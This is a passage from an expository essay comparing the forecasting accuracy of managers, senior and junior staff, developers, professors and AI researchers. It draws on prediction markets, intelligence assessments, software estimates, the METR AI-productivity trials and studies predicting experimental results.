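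Managers responded to such forecasts in different ways. One Google executive told a company meeting that the market had correctly forecast another failure to fill a senior post, a goal the company had by then missed for six quarters. The executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management changed its plans for the post and filled it the next quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four cases at other companies where senior management closed or restricted a market after it had forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. As at NASA, correct forecasts from lower-ranking staff were of little use when senior managers did not want them.

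In 2022 Google's second market ran a contest on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Six months into the contest, Google's rival OpenAI released ChatGPT. Schwarz recalls that most employees who were close to Google's own language models were much less surprised by ChatGPT's success than management was. This directly compares people who build AI with managers, but it relies on Schwarz's memory rather than scored forecasts. The contest couldn't test whether employees had predicted ChatGPT's success better, because its questions covered only Google's models and products, not its competitors'.

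Anthropic or Google could produce much better evidence than anything from 2007 by analysing their employees' internal bets by role and rank. According to Schwarz, Anthropic announced an internal prediction market in 2024, and The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reports that staff at both companies bet play money on matters such as when a team will finish a project.

### Senior and junior intelligence analysts

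Trading profits are an indirect measure of accuracy. The Canadian study measures it more directly because analysts attached an explicit probability to each forecast. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by the 15 analysts of a government division that covered the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. David Mandel, a behavioural scientist, explains in Policy Options that Alan Barnes ran that division. Barnes had assigned numbers to the analysts' verbal expressions of probability, so that "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. The numbers appeared only in internal drafts, so the officials who read the reports never saw them.

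Two outside experts determined what had happened. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts whose wording, such as "could" or "might", was too vague to convert to a probability, and others whose outcome was ambiguous. This might have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, but not by much. The Brier score rose only from 0.074 to 0.097 when Mandel and Barnes put the vague forecasts back in and treated each as a 50% guess.

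The analysts' score is 0.240 for the uncertainty of the events, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for miscalibration. The analysts discriminated very well, and 94% of their forecasts fell on the correct side of 50%. Their main fault was underconfidence, the reverse of Ana's error. Making their forecasts more extreme, for example by turning every 75% into 90% and every 90% into 100%, would have cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 points to 4.6.

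Senior analysts, generally those with more than four years in the unit, were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Mandel and Barnes measured this ability, called discrimination, by the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, so pure guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Senior analysts scored 0.951 and juniors 0.909 (p = 0.025), which means that seniors put about 5% of such pairs in the wrong order and juniors about 9%. The two groups were about equally underconfident.

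This result is tentative. The p-value treats the forecasts as independent, but each analyst wrote about 100 of them, and someone who misunderstands a country will misjudge it repeatedly. By the usual formula for clustered data, a correlation of only 0.01 among the errors of the same analyst would double the variance and raise the p-value to about 0.11. One exceptionally good senior analyst, or one very poor junior, might be responsible for much of the gap. Outsiders can't easily check this. The Government of Canada's *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2020) describes a public dataset that includes the experience of the analyst behind each forecast but doesn't identify analysts by name or code.

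The senior analysts may also have had easier questions. Discrimination varied more with difficulty than with seniority, at 0.966 for easier forecasts and 0.913 for harder ones. When Mandel and Barnes put difficulty, experience and several other factors into one model of the outcomes, difficulty mattered and experience had no significant effect. They don't report how questions were assigned. If managers gave the hardest ones to the most experienced analysts, as one might expect, the true gap between senior and junior analysts would be larger than it looks.

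Finally, the analyst's manager reviewed every forecast, and colleagues often contributed. If the juniors' drafts were heavily edited, that would have narrowed the gap. And because managers reviewed both sets of forecasts, the study can't compare analysts with managers, so it compares Ana with Dara but neither of them with Ben.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, objected to the high marks given to the unit as a whole. Nearly all the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and more than half scored 0 or 0.01, which is almost perfect. Experts labelled some questions "harder" only after the event, when it is difficult to remember how uncertain things had seemed, and Tetlock and Mellers asked what those questions were harder than. In Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, where many questions ran for five years or more, experience made no difference to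 accuracy. These criticisms matter less for the comparison between senior and junior analysts, because both groups worked in the same division on similar time scales. But they suggest that an advantage on six-month questions may not extend to five-year ones.

Later work partly answers the objection. For *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) collected 3,622 more forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. Accuracy was again high, and it was just as high for the key judgements at the top of a report, which are less likely to be trivial. In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed about a decade of this research and again found high accuracy and underconfidence. Neither paper lists a new comparison of senior and junior analysts among its main findings, so the result on seniority is still based on 15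 people.

### What years of service measure

Senior people did better in the Canadian unit, while at Google the traders nearest the top did worse. But "senior" means different things in the two cases. The Canadian analysts were senior because they had spent years doing the same work, and they were still doing it. The Google result is about rank, with length of service held constant, and length of service by itself had no effect on profits. So experience could help a forecaster a little even if promotion away from the work does not.

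Experience could improve forecasts because people learn. Analysts who make a hundred forecasts and find out what happened get the kind of practice that Shanteau's conditions call for, although few intelligence agencies track outcomes. What people learn may also apply only where they learned it. Google's newcomers grew less optimistic as they discovered how the company treated its deadlines, but that knowledge would be of limited use at another firm. Barnes sometimes counted an analyst as senior for having worked or travelled widely in the region, so part of the gap between senior and junior Canadian analysts may reflect knowledge of the Middle East rather than skill at forecasting.

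Alternatively, average accuracy may rise with tenure only because poor forecasters leave. Suppose five of ten recruits are right 80% of the time and the other five 60%, for an average of 70%. If four of the weaker five have left after four years, the remaining six average about 77%, even though none of them has improved.

In Google's market, only 36% of the people who traded in one quarter traded again in the next, and those who had done badly were less likely to return. In the 2008 analysis, people who had made more trades earned higher returns. But when Cowgill and Zitzewitz controlled for each trader's past performance, the number of earlier trades no longer predicted returns. This suggests lasting differences between people, but it doesn't rule out learning, since traders who learn quickly also build up good records. At Koch, where 97% of traders stayed on from one period to the next,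 those with more practice did slightly worse than others with equally good records.

Research on forecasting tournaments supports both explanations. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts about world politics over two years. Their skill was surprisingly stable, and intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted it. An organisation would therefore end up with better senior forecasters just by keeping its ablest recruits. But training in probability and working in teams also predicted accuracy, and an organisation can provide both in an analyst's first month.

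Following the same people over time would show whether forecasters improve with experience or the weaker ones leave. Two of the Canadian analysts moved from junior to senior during the study and contributed forecasts to both groups. If their later forecasts were clearly better than their earlier ones, departures couldn't explain the improvement, though two analysts are a very small sample.

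## Software developers forecasting their own work

The Google employees who bet on their own projects made no systematic profit, even though they knew how the work was going. Software estimates allow a closer look at such forecasts, because a company must predict how many hours a job will take before bidding for it and can later compare the prediction with its time sheets. Moløkken-Østvold (2004), in *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects*, reviewed earlier surveys and found that 60–80% of projects needed more work than estimated. The average overrun was 30–40%.

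Most software effort estimates rely on human judgement rather than a formula (Jørgensen, *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*). *Estimation of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) reviewed 16 studies that compared the two methods, and human judgement was more accurate on average in ten of them. People apparently know something about a job that the formulas leave out, though it is less clear which people know the most.

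### Estimates by role

Moløkken-Østvold and Magne Jørgensen tested this at a Norwegian web-development company with about 70 employees, in an experiment published in 2005. They had found no earlier research on how estimates differ between roles in such a company. They paid 20 of the company's staff, five from each of four roles, to estimate the same job, which was to put a publisher's technical encyclopaedia online with searching, subscriptions and card payment. Each participant read the publisher's two-page specification and spent just under an hour estimating the most likely number of working hours.

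The company had only just started the real job, and none of the participants knew about it. The job took 2,365 hours, nearly twice the 1,240 the company had planned.

| Role | The five estimates (hours) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement managers, who handle customers and contracts | 547; 1,200; 1,550; 1,850; 2,286 | 1,487 |
| Designers | 620; 1,140; 1,260; 1,500; 1,500 | 1,204 |
| Project managers | 300; 914; 960; 984; 1,820 | 996 |
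| Developers | 220; 585; 660; 900; 960 | 665 |

All 20 estimates were too low, and the developers' were the lowest. Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen had predicted that technical staff would be more optimistic. They counted project managers as technical because most had been programmers. With that grouping, technical staff estimated 830 hours on average and the others 1,345 (p = 0.02).

Grouping participants by programming background differs from separating practitioners from managers. The ten managers of both kinds gave a mean estimate of 1,241 hours, compared with 935 hours for the ten people who design or program, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that people with a programming background underestimate web projects more than their colleagues do, but only weak evidence that managers estimate better than the people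 they direct.

A single job also can't show who forecasts best in general, and the encyclopaedia overran its plan by an unusual amount. Across 275 projects in 2001, the company worked about 18% more hours than it could bill for. If the encyclopaedia had exceeded its plan by only 18%, it would have taken roughly 1,460 hours. The technical staff's average forecast would still have been about 630 hours too low, compared with about 115 for the other staff, so the unusual overrun doesn't explain why the other staff came closer.

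### Why the technical staff guessed low

Eight of the ten technical participants worked from the bottom up, listing the activities, estimating the hours for each and adding them up. Only two of the non-technical participants did this, while six started from the project as a whole, for instance by recalling how long similar jobs had taken, which is close to Kahneman's outside view. People who know how to build something can list the activities involved, but their estimates omit any they forget. The company's chief project manager thought that forgotten activities were the main reason for low estimates.

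The choice of method probably explains only part of the gap between the two groups of staff. The median was 937 hours for bottom-up estimates and 1,260 hours for top-down estimates. That difference is smaller than the gap between the groups and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen also point to incentives. The company judged its developers partly on speed, so a low estimate made a developer look competent. It judged designers on the quality of their work, so they gained from having more time. If these incentives affected the estimates, the designers' higher numbers may reflect a wish for more time as much as better foresight. Employees in every role also got little feedback on how their estimates had turned out, so the developers had no prompt to correct theirs.

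After the individual round, the participants formed five groups of four, with mixed backgrounds, and agreed on new estimates. These ranged from 1,100 to 2,251 hours, so even the lowest was above the individual average of 1,088. Discussion produced more accurate estimates than averaging the twenty individual ones, perhaps because each person remembered activities that the others had missed.

### Which engineers underestimate

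The web company's staff were estimating a whole team's work. In *Characteristics of Software Engineers with Optimistic Predictions*, Jørgensen, Faugli and Gruschke describe an experiment in which 20 software professionals estimated their own work on the same five programming tasks, then completed them. Their optimism was mild on such small tasks, with a typical estimate 14% below the time used. Most of them thought they were at least 60% likely to finish within 10% of their estimate, but they did so only 15% of the time.

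Jørgensen and colleagues then looked for signs that could identify the more optimistic engineers in advance. They took every possible pair and checked how often a given sign picked out the one who underestimated more, which a coin toss would do half the time. Underestimating the first three tasks was the best sign, and was right for 68% of pairs on the last two. Greater confidence was right for 61%. Slower programming was right for only 56%, so being good at the work was barely any guide to being realistic about it. (With only 20 people, differences of a few points between these signs mean little.)

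General temperament doesn't help much in predicting people's estimates either. In *Prediction of Overoptimistic Predictions*, Jørgensen and Faugli gave 14 senior project managers a questionnaire about their outlook on life and found hardly any relation between their answers and their estimates for a real project.

The findings on experience are mixed. Jørgensen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people with more relevant experience gave somewhat better estimates. At the web company, participants with longer careers gave slightly lower, and therefore less accurate, estimates, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Having done three very similar jobs may matter more than ten years in the industry. Someone choosing between two engineers' estimates should check how accurate their previous estimates were, and be wary of the engineer who sounds surer.

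### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's belief that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. The famous examples are public works, such as the Sydney Opera House, which was due to open in 1963 for $7 million. A smaller version opened in 1973 for $102 million. But the people behind such projects may give low estimates on purpose to win approval.

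For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 55, and the 55 excludes four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their own best estimate. When asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it could, they predicted 49 days on average, and fewer than half finished even by then.

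The students' predictions for their theses still had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so those who expected to take longer usually did. A supervisor who knew about the bias could have added three weeks to every prediction and got quite useful forecasts, just as someone could correct Ana's overconfidence in the imagined laboratory.

In a later study, Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they made predictions. The students mostly imagined how the work would go and paid little attention to how long earlier assignments had taken. When they explained why they had been late before, they tended to blame outside, one-off causes. Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic who never finishes the work she takes home at weekends. She blames the last failure on a visit from her in-laws and expects to finish everything this weekend because they are away. In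 a fourth study, the optimism disappeared among students who were told to connect their past experience with the prediction.

In the fifth study, observers predicted when somebody else would finish. They made more use of the person's past record, and they overestimated how long the work would take, whereas people predicting their own work underestimated it. Outsiders therefore don't share the insiders' optimism, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. According to Buehler and colleagues, observers have less motive to excuse earlier delays, and they know too little about the other person's plans to make up a hopeful story.

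A manager can be an observer or an insider, depending on the forecast. Ben is an observer when he forecasts Ana's training run, but he is as much an insider as the students were when he forecasts the department's own deadline. The optimism is also not limited to students. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, cites studies that found it in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

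### The METR trial of AI coding tools

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to forecast how much AI would change the time their work took. The developers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and had been on their project for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

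The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When allowed to use AI, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time. Becker and colleagues also described the study to 54 machine-learning experts from leading AI laboratories and universities and to 34 economists, and asked them to predict the result.

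| | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 119 minutes |

The measured slowdown is uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%, but every forecast had the wrong sign. The developers missed by 43 percentage points and the machine-learning experts by 57. Knowing the projects at first hand seems to have helped a little, while knowing about AI gave the experts no advantage over the economists. A baseline forecast of no change would have missed by 19 points and beaten all three groups. (The trial didn't collect forecasts from the developers' managers, and many open-source developers don't have one.)

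Outsiders had some excuse, because the setting was hard for AI. The projects had strict standards and averaged over a million lines of code, and the slowdown was larger on tasks the developers already knew how to do. Forecasts made with a typical programmer in mind might have been right for that programmer. But Becker and colleagues had given the experts detailed information about the projects, and the developers already knew the projects well.

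As with the theses, the developers' forecasts were informative. Their correlation with the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. The developers could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged a factor that affected all the AI tasks.

### How they could still be wrong afterwards

The developers' estimate of 20% is harder to explain than their forecast, because they gave it after weeks of using the tools. One reason for the error is that nobody did the same task twice. A developer who fixes a bug in 90 minutes with AI never finds out that it would have taken 75 without it. The difference shows up only in the average over many randomly assigned tasks, which the developers didn't have.

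Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent a good deal of their checking time on suggestions they didn't use. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for taking less time, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether people were accepting slower work because it was easier.

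The misjudgement may also have prolonged the slowdown. Developers in the AI condition were free to ignore the tools, and presumably would have stopped using them if they had noticed that AI was slowing them down.

Developers' memory of past work is not much of a safeguard against poor forecasts. A year after the five programming tasks, Jørgensen and colleagues asked the participants how long the tasks had taken. Of the 18 who replied, only 8 relied on memory, and on average the work had taken those 8 about half as long as they recalled. This error made them look slower than they had been, so people don't always misremember in their own favour and may simply be bad at remembering durations.

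### What has changed since

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and this time the estimates showed a speedup instead of a slowdown. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time, so neither result rules out no effect. But METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

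In a progress report from the same month, METR (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. The returning developers' 18% isn't far from the 24% that the original group had forecast a year earlier, so a forecast that was badly wrong about the tools the group was using may have been roughly right about the tools that came next.

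There are also signs that developers can tell where AI will help. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This makes METR's worry about the missing tasks more serious, because developers who can recognise the tasks that suit AI best can also withhold them from the experiment.

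Developers' own estimates of the speedup are far higher than any figure from the trials. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value they produced with AI were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times as much as without it, depending on how the question was worded.

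METR explains how both answers could be sincere. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works at the usual speed for the rest of the week. By one way of counting, the academic is 3.9 times as fast (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30). But nobody would have made the website without AI, and it may not be worth much.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both were overstating their gains. Respondents also estimated in retrospect that the gain in March 2025 was 1.3 times, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. They could have been right, since they were mostly different people doing different work, but the developers in the first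 trial had also believed they were getting a similar gain.

METR recommends that AI companies put such questions to managers or productivity researchers, whose answers might be less biased than those of the people using the tools. Nobody has yet tested whether they are. Managers don't have the users' feeling of working faster, but those who chose and paid for the tools have their own reason to think the tools work.

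METR's own staff, who are mostly technical workers, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew how wrong the first trial's developers had been and lowered their own estimates accordingly. They may also have lowered them too far, or their work may suit AI less well.

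## Professors, students and AI researchers predicting experimental results

Senior and junior people rarely forecast the same things, which makes their accuracy hard to compare. The Canadian intelligence unit may have given its senior analysts harder questions, and Google's employees chose which bets to make. Experiments avoid this problem, because a researcher can ask professors and students to predict the same study and score all the predictions against the actual results.

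### Fifteen predictions about a dull task

*Predicting Experimental Results*, by the economists DellaVigna and Pope (2016), compares forecasts with the results of an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online jobs. Nearly 10,000 people were paid $1 each to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. Each pair of presses earned a point. The instructions came in 18 versions, or treatments, which differed only in a paragraph about motivation. One version offered a bonus of 4 cents per 100 points, another gave a bonus to the Red Cross instead, and a third offered no bonus but mentioned that many people had scored above 2,000. About 550 people saw each version, so the average scores are quite precise.

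Forecasters learned the results of three treatments. People averaged 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with 1 cent per 100 points and 2,175 with 10 cents. The forecasters then predicted the average score in each of the other 15 treatments. DellaVigna and Pope didn't look at those results until the academics had answered.

They invited 314 economists and psychologists, of whom 208 gave a complete set of forecasts. They also collected forecasts from economics PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and other Mechanical Turk workers. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the forecaster ranked the treatments in exactly the right order, and random guessing would average 0.

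| Forecasters | Typical individual's error (points) | Error of the group's average forecast | Individual rank correlation | Rank correlation for averages of 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 academics | 169 | 93 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 147 PhD students | 171 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 158 undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 160 MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 762 online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.87 |

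The typical academic's forecast was off by 8% to 9% of the average score. The average of all 208 academics' forecasts was off by 5%, and it was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. Averaging just a few forecasts achieves most of that gain. Averaging the forecasts of five randomly chosen academics cut the error from 169 points to 114, and averaging 20 cut it to 99.

Academics were clearly better than undergraduates, MBA students and online workers at predicting the scores themselves, but no better at predicting how the treatments would rank. The other groups erred mostly by setting all their forecasts too low. A quarter of the online workers were at least 200 points too low on average, yet they could tell which treatments would work better. A professor's forecast is therefore more useful for estimating the size of an effect than for choosing which of several ideas to try.

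The MBA students were the group in the study most like managers, and DellaVigna and Pope thought the students' experience of incentives at work might help them. The MBA students' forecasts were slightly less accurate than the undergraduates', though the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Academic rank and citations

Assistant professors, the most junior rank, predicted the results more accurately than their seniors. On average, full professors' errors were 16 points larger, and those of associate professors, the middle rank, were 24 points larger. The first gap could be chance (p ≈ 0.06), and the evidence for the second is slightly stronger (p ≈ 0.04). PhD students had about the same average error as the academics as a whole and were slightly better at ranking the treatments.

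These gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals. The academics' errors had a standard deviation of 56 points, so if the errors were roughly normally distributed, a random assistant professor would be more accurate than a random full professor about 58% of the time.

Citations are a fair measure of fame among researchers, and a tenfold increase in an academic's citations also went with about 10 points more error. But rank and citations are correlated, and when DellaVigna and Pope put both into one regression along with the academics' fields, none of them had a clear effect. So there is no firm evidence that eminence makes forecasters worse. A large benefit from seniority is unlikely, though, because the 95% interval for the simple comparison extends only to full professors having about one point less error than assistant professors.

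DellaVigna and Pope found no sign that high-ranking or much-cited academics put in less effort by rushing the survey or reading it less carefully. Eminent academics were less likely to respond, though. Based on the numbers invited and completed, roughly nine in ten assistant professors finished the survey, compared with a little over half of full professors. If the full professors who took part were those who most enjoyed forecasting, full professors in general may be less accurate than these results suggest.

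Knowing the subject didn't improve forecasts either. Academics who had written a paper on the idea behind a treatment predicted that treatment about 9 points worse than their other forecasts would suggest. The gap could be due to chance, but the data rule out an improvement of more than about 8 points. Academics who had used Mechanical Turk in their own research did no better than those who hadn't.

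Knowing the literature may have made academics' forecasts worse for one treatment. It paid 1 cent for every 1,000 points, a tenth of the smallest bonus the forecasters knew about. DellaVigna and Pope label it "Pay Enough or Don't Pay", after the idea that a tiny payment can motivate people less than no payment. Academics predicted an average of 1,657 points, not far above the result with no bonus, but the actual score was 1,883. Averaging forecasts can't remove a mistake that a whole field shares, which may be why the average forecasts of 20 online workers ranked the treatments more accurately than those of 20 academics.

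The academics were asked how many of the 15 forecasts various groups would get within 100 points of the truth. They expected the 15 most-cited academics to do better than academics in general and PhD students to do worse, and they were wrong about both groups. They correctly predicted that they themselves would get about six forecasts that close.

### Why a trial question was a better guide than credentials

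Predicting one of the 15 treatments took hardly any knowledge of psychology. It paid 4 cents per 100 points, and forecasters already had the results for 1 cent (2,029 points) and 10 cents (2,175 points), so the answer almost had to lie between them. The actual result was 2,132, so any guess in that range would have missed by at most 103 points. Academics missed by 88 on average, PhD students by 104, undergraduates by 163 and online workers by 265. Many of the online workers must have ignored or misread the results they were given.

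DellaVigna and Pope used this treatment as a trial question. Among online workers, each 100 points of extra accuracy on it tended to go with 31 points of extra accuracy on the other 14 treatments. The figure was 24 points among students and about 10 among academics. Forecasts of the Red Cross treatments were also a useful guide to accuracy on other treatments.

Their model of forecasting explains why this works. Write $f_{ik}$ for person $i$'s forecast of treatment $k$, and $y_k$ for the result. The error is then

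$$f_{ik} - y_k = c_k + b_i + \sigma_i\,\varepsilon_{ik}.$$

The first term, $c_k$, is a mistake everyone makes about that treatment, such as expecting too little from tiny payments. The second, $b_i$, is the person's habit of guessing too high or too low throughout. The last is random noise, which increases with $\sigma_i$. Averaging many forecasts shrinks the noise and the differences in habit but does not reduce $c_k$, so the academics' average error stopped falling at about 93 points, however many forecasts were averaged.

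A good answer to a trial question is evidence that $b_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are both small, which makes forecasts accurate. A professorship or many citations are evidence of influential research, which takes many abilities besides forecasting, and hardly any academics record how their predictions turned out.

The trial question was much less useful among the academics because they were so alike. DellaVigna and Pope found that the correlation between one person's errors on two different treatments was only 0.09 for academics, against 0.29 for everyone else. They used the trial question and measures of effort and confidence to pick out the most promising fifth of the students, whose average forecast missed by 73 points. The academics' average forecast missed by 95 on the same 14 treatments. When they applied the same method to the academics, the selected group did no better than the full 208. Academics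 have all passed years of selection, so identifying the best forecaster among them would take a longer record than one easy question.

### A hundred more projects

All of this comes from one experiment on pressing keys. DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt's *Forecasting Social Science* (2025) analyses a much broader collection of 53,298 forecasts about the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers invite predictions of their findings before publishing them. More than 4,700 people took part, and 66 of the projects had results by the time of the analysis.

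On average, forecasters overestimated treatment effects, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were more accurate than non-academics. DellaVigna and Vivalt called this advantage slight in their first abstract but dropped the word from the revised one. As in the key-pressing experiment, expertise in a project's field did not increase accuracy. The main findings don't compare career stages, so they don't show whether professors on the platform were more accurate than PhD students.

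On the Social Science Prediction Platform, a panel of motivated repeat forecasters did better than other users, but not all repeat forecasters outside the panel did. The platform describes an early version of the panel as more than 90 academic researchers who are paid to answer its surveys regularly. The panel's success could come from practice, the pay or the kind of person who applies.

More surprisingly, forecasters who felt surer of their answers were less accurate. In the key-pressing experiment, more confident students and online workers had made better forecasts, while confidence made no clear difference among academics. Vivalt (2025) followed individuals across projects and found that the new result was due to overconfident people. Neither study gives a reason to trust academics' predictions more when they sound sure.

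*Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023), a large study, found that social scientists who specialised in the subject they were predicting were more accurate than those who didn't. So were those who used simple models and worked from earlier data. But on average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

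The difference may come from what people were forecasting. Specialists are more likely to know how a social trend has moved in the past. With a new experiment, they have no earlier results from the same experiment, so they have to reason from theories and other experiments, which may mislead them.

### Professors against the general public

Even if full professors predict no better than PhD students, they can predict better than the general public. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economics professors and about 6,200 German adults to predict what share of people in a survey would say Germany should spend more on its schools. The actual share was 77%. The professors predicted 65% on average and the public 47%, so the professors' error was less than half as large. The professors were also better at predicting how much opinion would change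 when people learned what schools already cost.

In the key-pressing experiment, full and assistant professors differed in accuracy by about a tenth of their typical error. The gap between professors and the public is much wider than any gap between academic ranks.

Professors who specialised in the economics of education had hardly any advantage over other professors, so the group's success didn't depend on knowing about schools. When Grewenig and colleagues asked people how they had reached their forecasts, 57% of the public cited intuition or gut feeling, while professors more often described a chain of reasoning. Members of the public who reasoned in steps did better than the rest of the public, but still worse than professors. The remaining gap may come partly from training in economics and partly from universities selecting people who are good at this sort of task, but the study can't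 separate the two.

Some of the public were also told that 78% had favoured more spending in a similar survey in 2019, but their average prediction rose only from 47% to 53%. Anyone who repeated the 2019 figure would have missed by one percentage point and been more accurate than the professors.

### Choosing the better of two AI ideas

AI researchers predict experimental results whenever they decide which idea to spend computing time on. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested the accuracy of such predictions in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and summarized each method without its results. The task was to say which method had performed better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

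In the human part of the test, 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, judged 45 such pairs. Five researchers with a relevant background judged the pairs on each of five topics, and 68% of the 25 had published on the topic they judged. Their majority vote picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

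With only 45 pairs, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 35% to 63%, so the experts could be somewhat better than chance. But if individual experts had even a little skill, their majority vote should be more accurate than they are individually. If five people are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 68% of the time. The experts scored far below that.

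Wen and colleagues also report a "ceiling" of 60%, calculated by keeping only the best-scoring expert for each topic. This figure isn't evidence that the top scorers were skilled or would do well again, because they were chosen after the scores were known and each topic had about nine pairs. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the best score would average about 69%. The experts agreed with each other a little more often than coin tosses would, which lowers that benchmark slightly.

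The researchers had between 14 and more than 14,000 citations. That range is wide enough to compare famous and unknown researchers, but each topic had only five researchers and a different set of pairs, so any such comparison would be mostly noise.

Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and let it search earlier papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), seven more than the experts. That lead could be luck, but the model scored 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs, too large a sample for luck to explain the score. It was also graded more strictly than the experts, since an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. The same model had scored about 52% before the extra training, so it apparently learned from the outcomes of thousands of older pairs, which is more feedback than any human researcher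 gets.

The test included pairs in which the idea with more complicated mathematics had lost, and on these the mathematics often misled the human experts. In another check, Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to descriptions of the losing ideas, and the model's accuracy held up. They didn't report trying this on people, though it would be a good test of the halo effect.

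The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, judged strangers' methods from summaries, and received a flat $50 regardless of accuracy. A researcher predicting their own next experiment knows the code, the data and what went wrong in recent attempts. The result is therefore good evidence that published specialists can't reliably predict from a description which method will do better, but weak evidence about forecasts by people doing the experiment.

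Later researchers have mostly trained better models instead of testing more people. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) drew pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and found that small models with suitable training matched or beat the strongest general ones. *SciPredict* (2026) covers experiments in the natural sciences and includes human forecasters predicting results in their own fields.

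### How ideas looked before and after the work

Reviewers make a looser forecast when they score a research idea that nobody has tried. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) checked such scores by having people carry out the ideas. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored ideas from human experts and from a system using the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which. For the new study, 43 researchers each received one of these ideas at random, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

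| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

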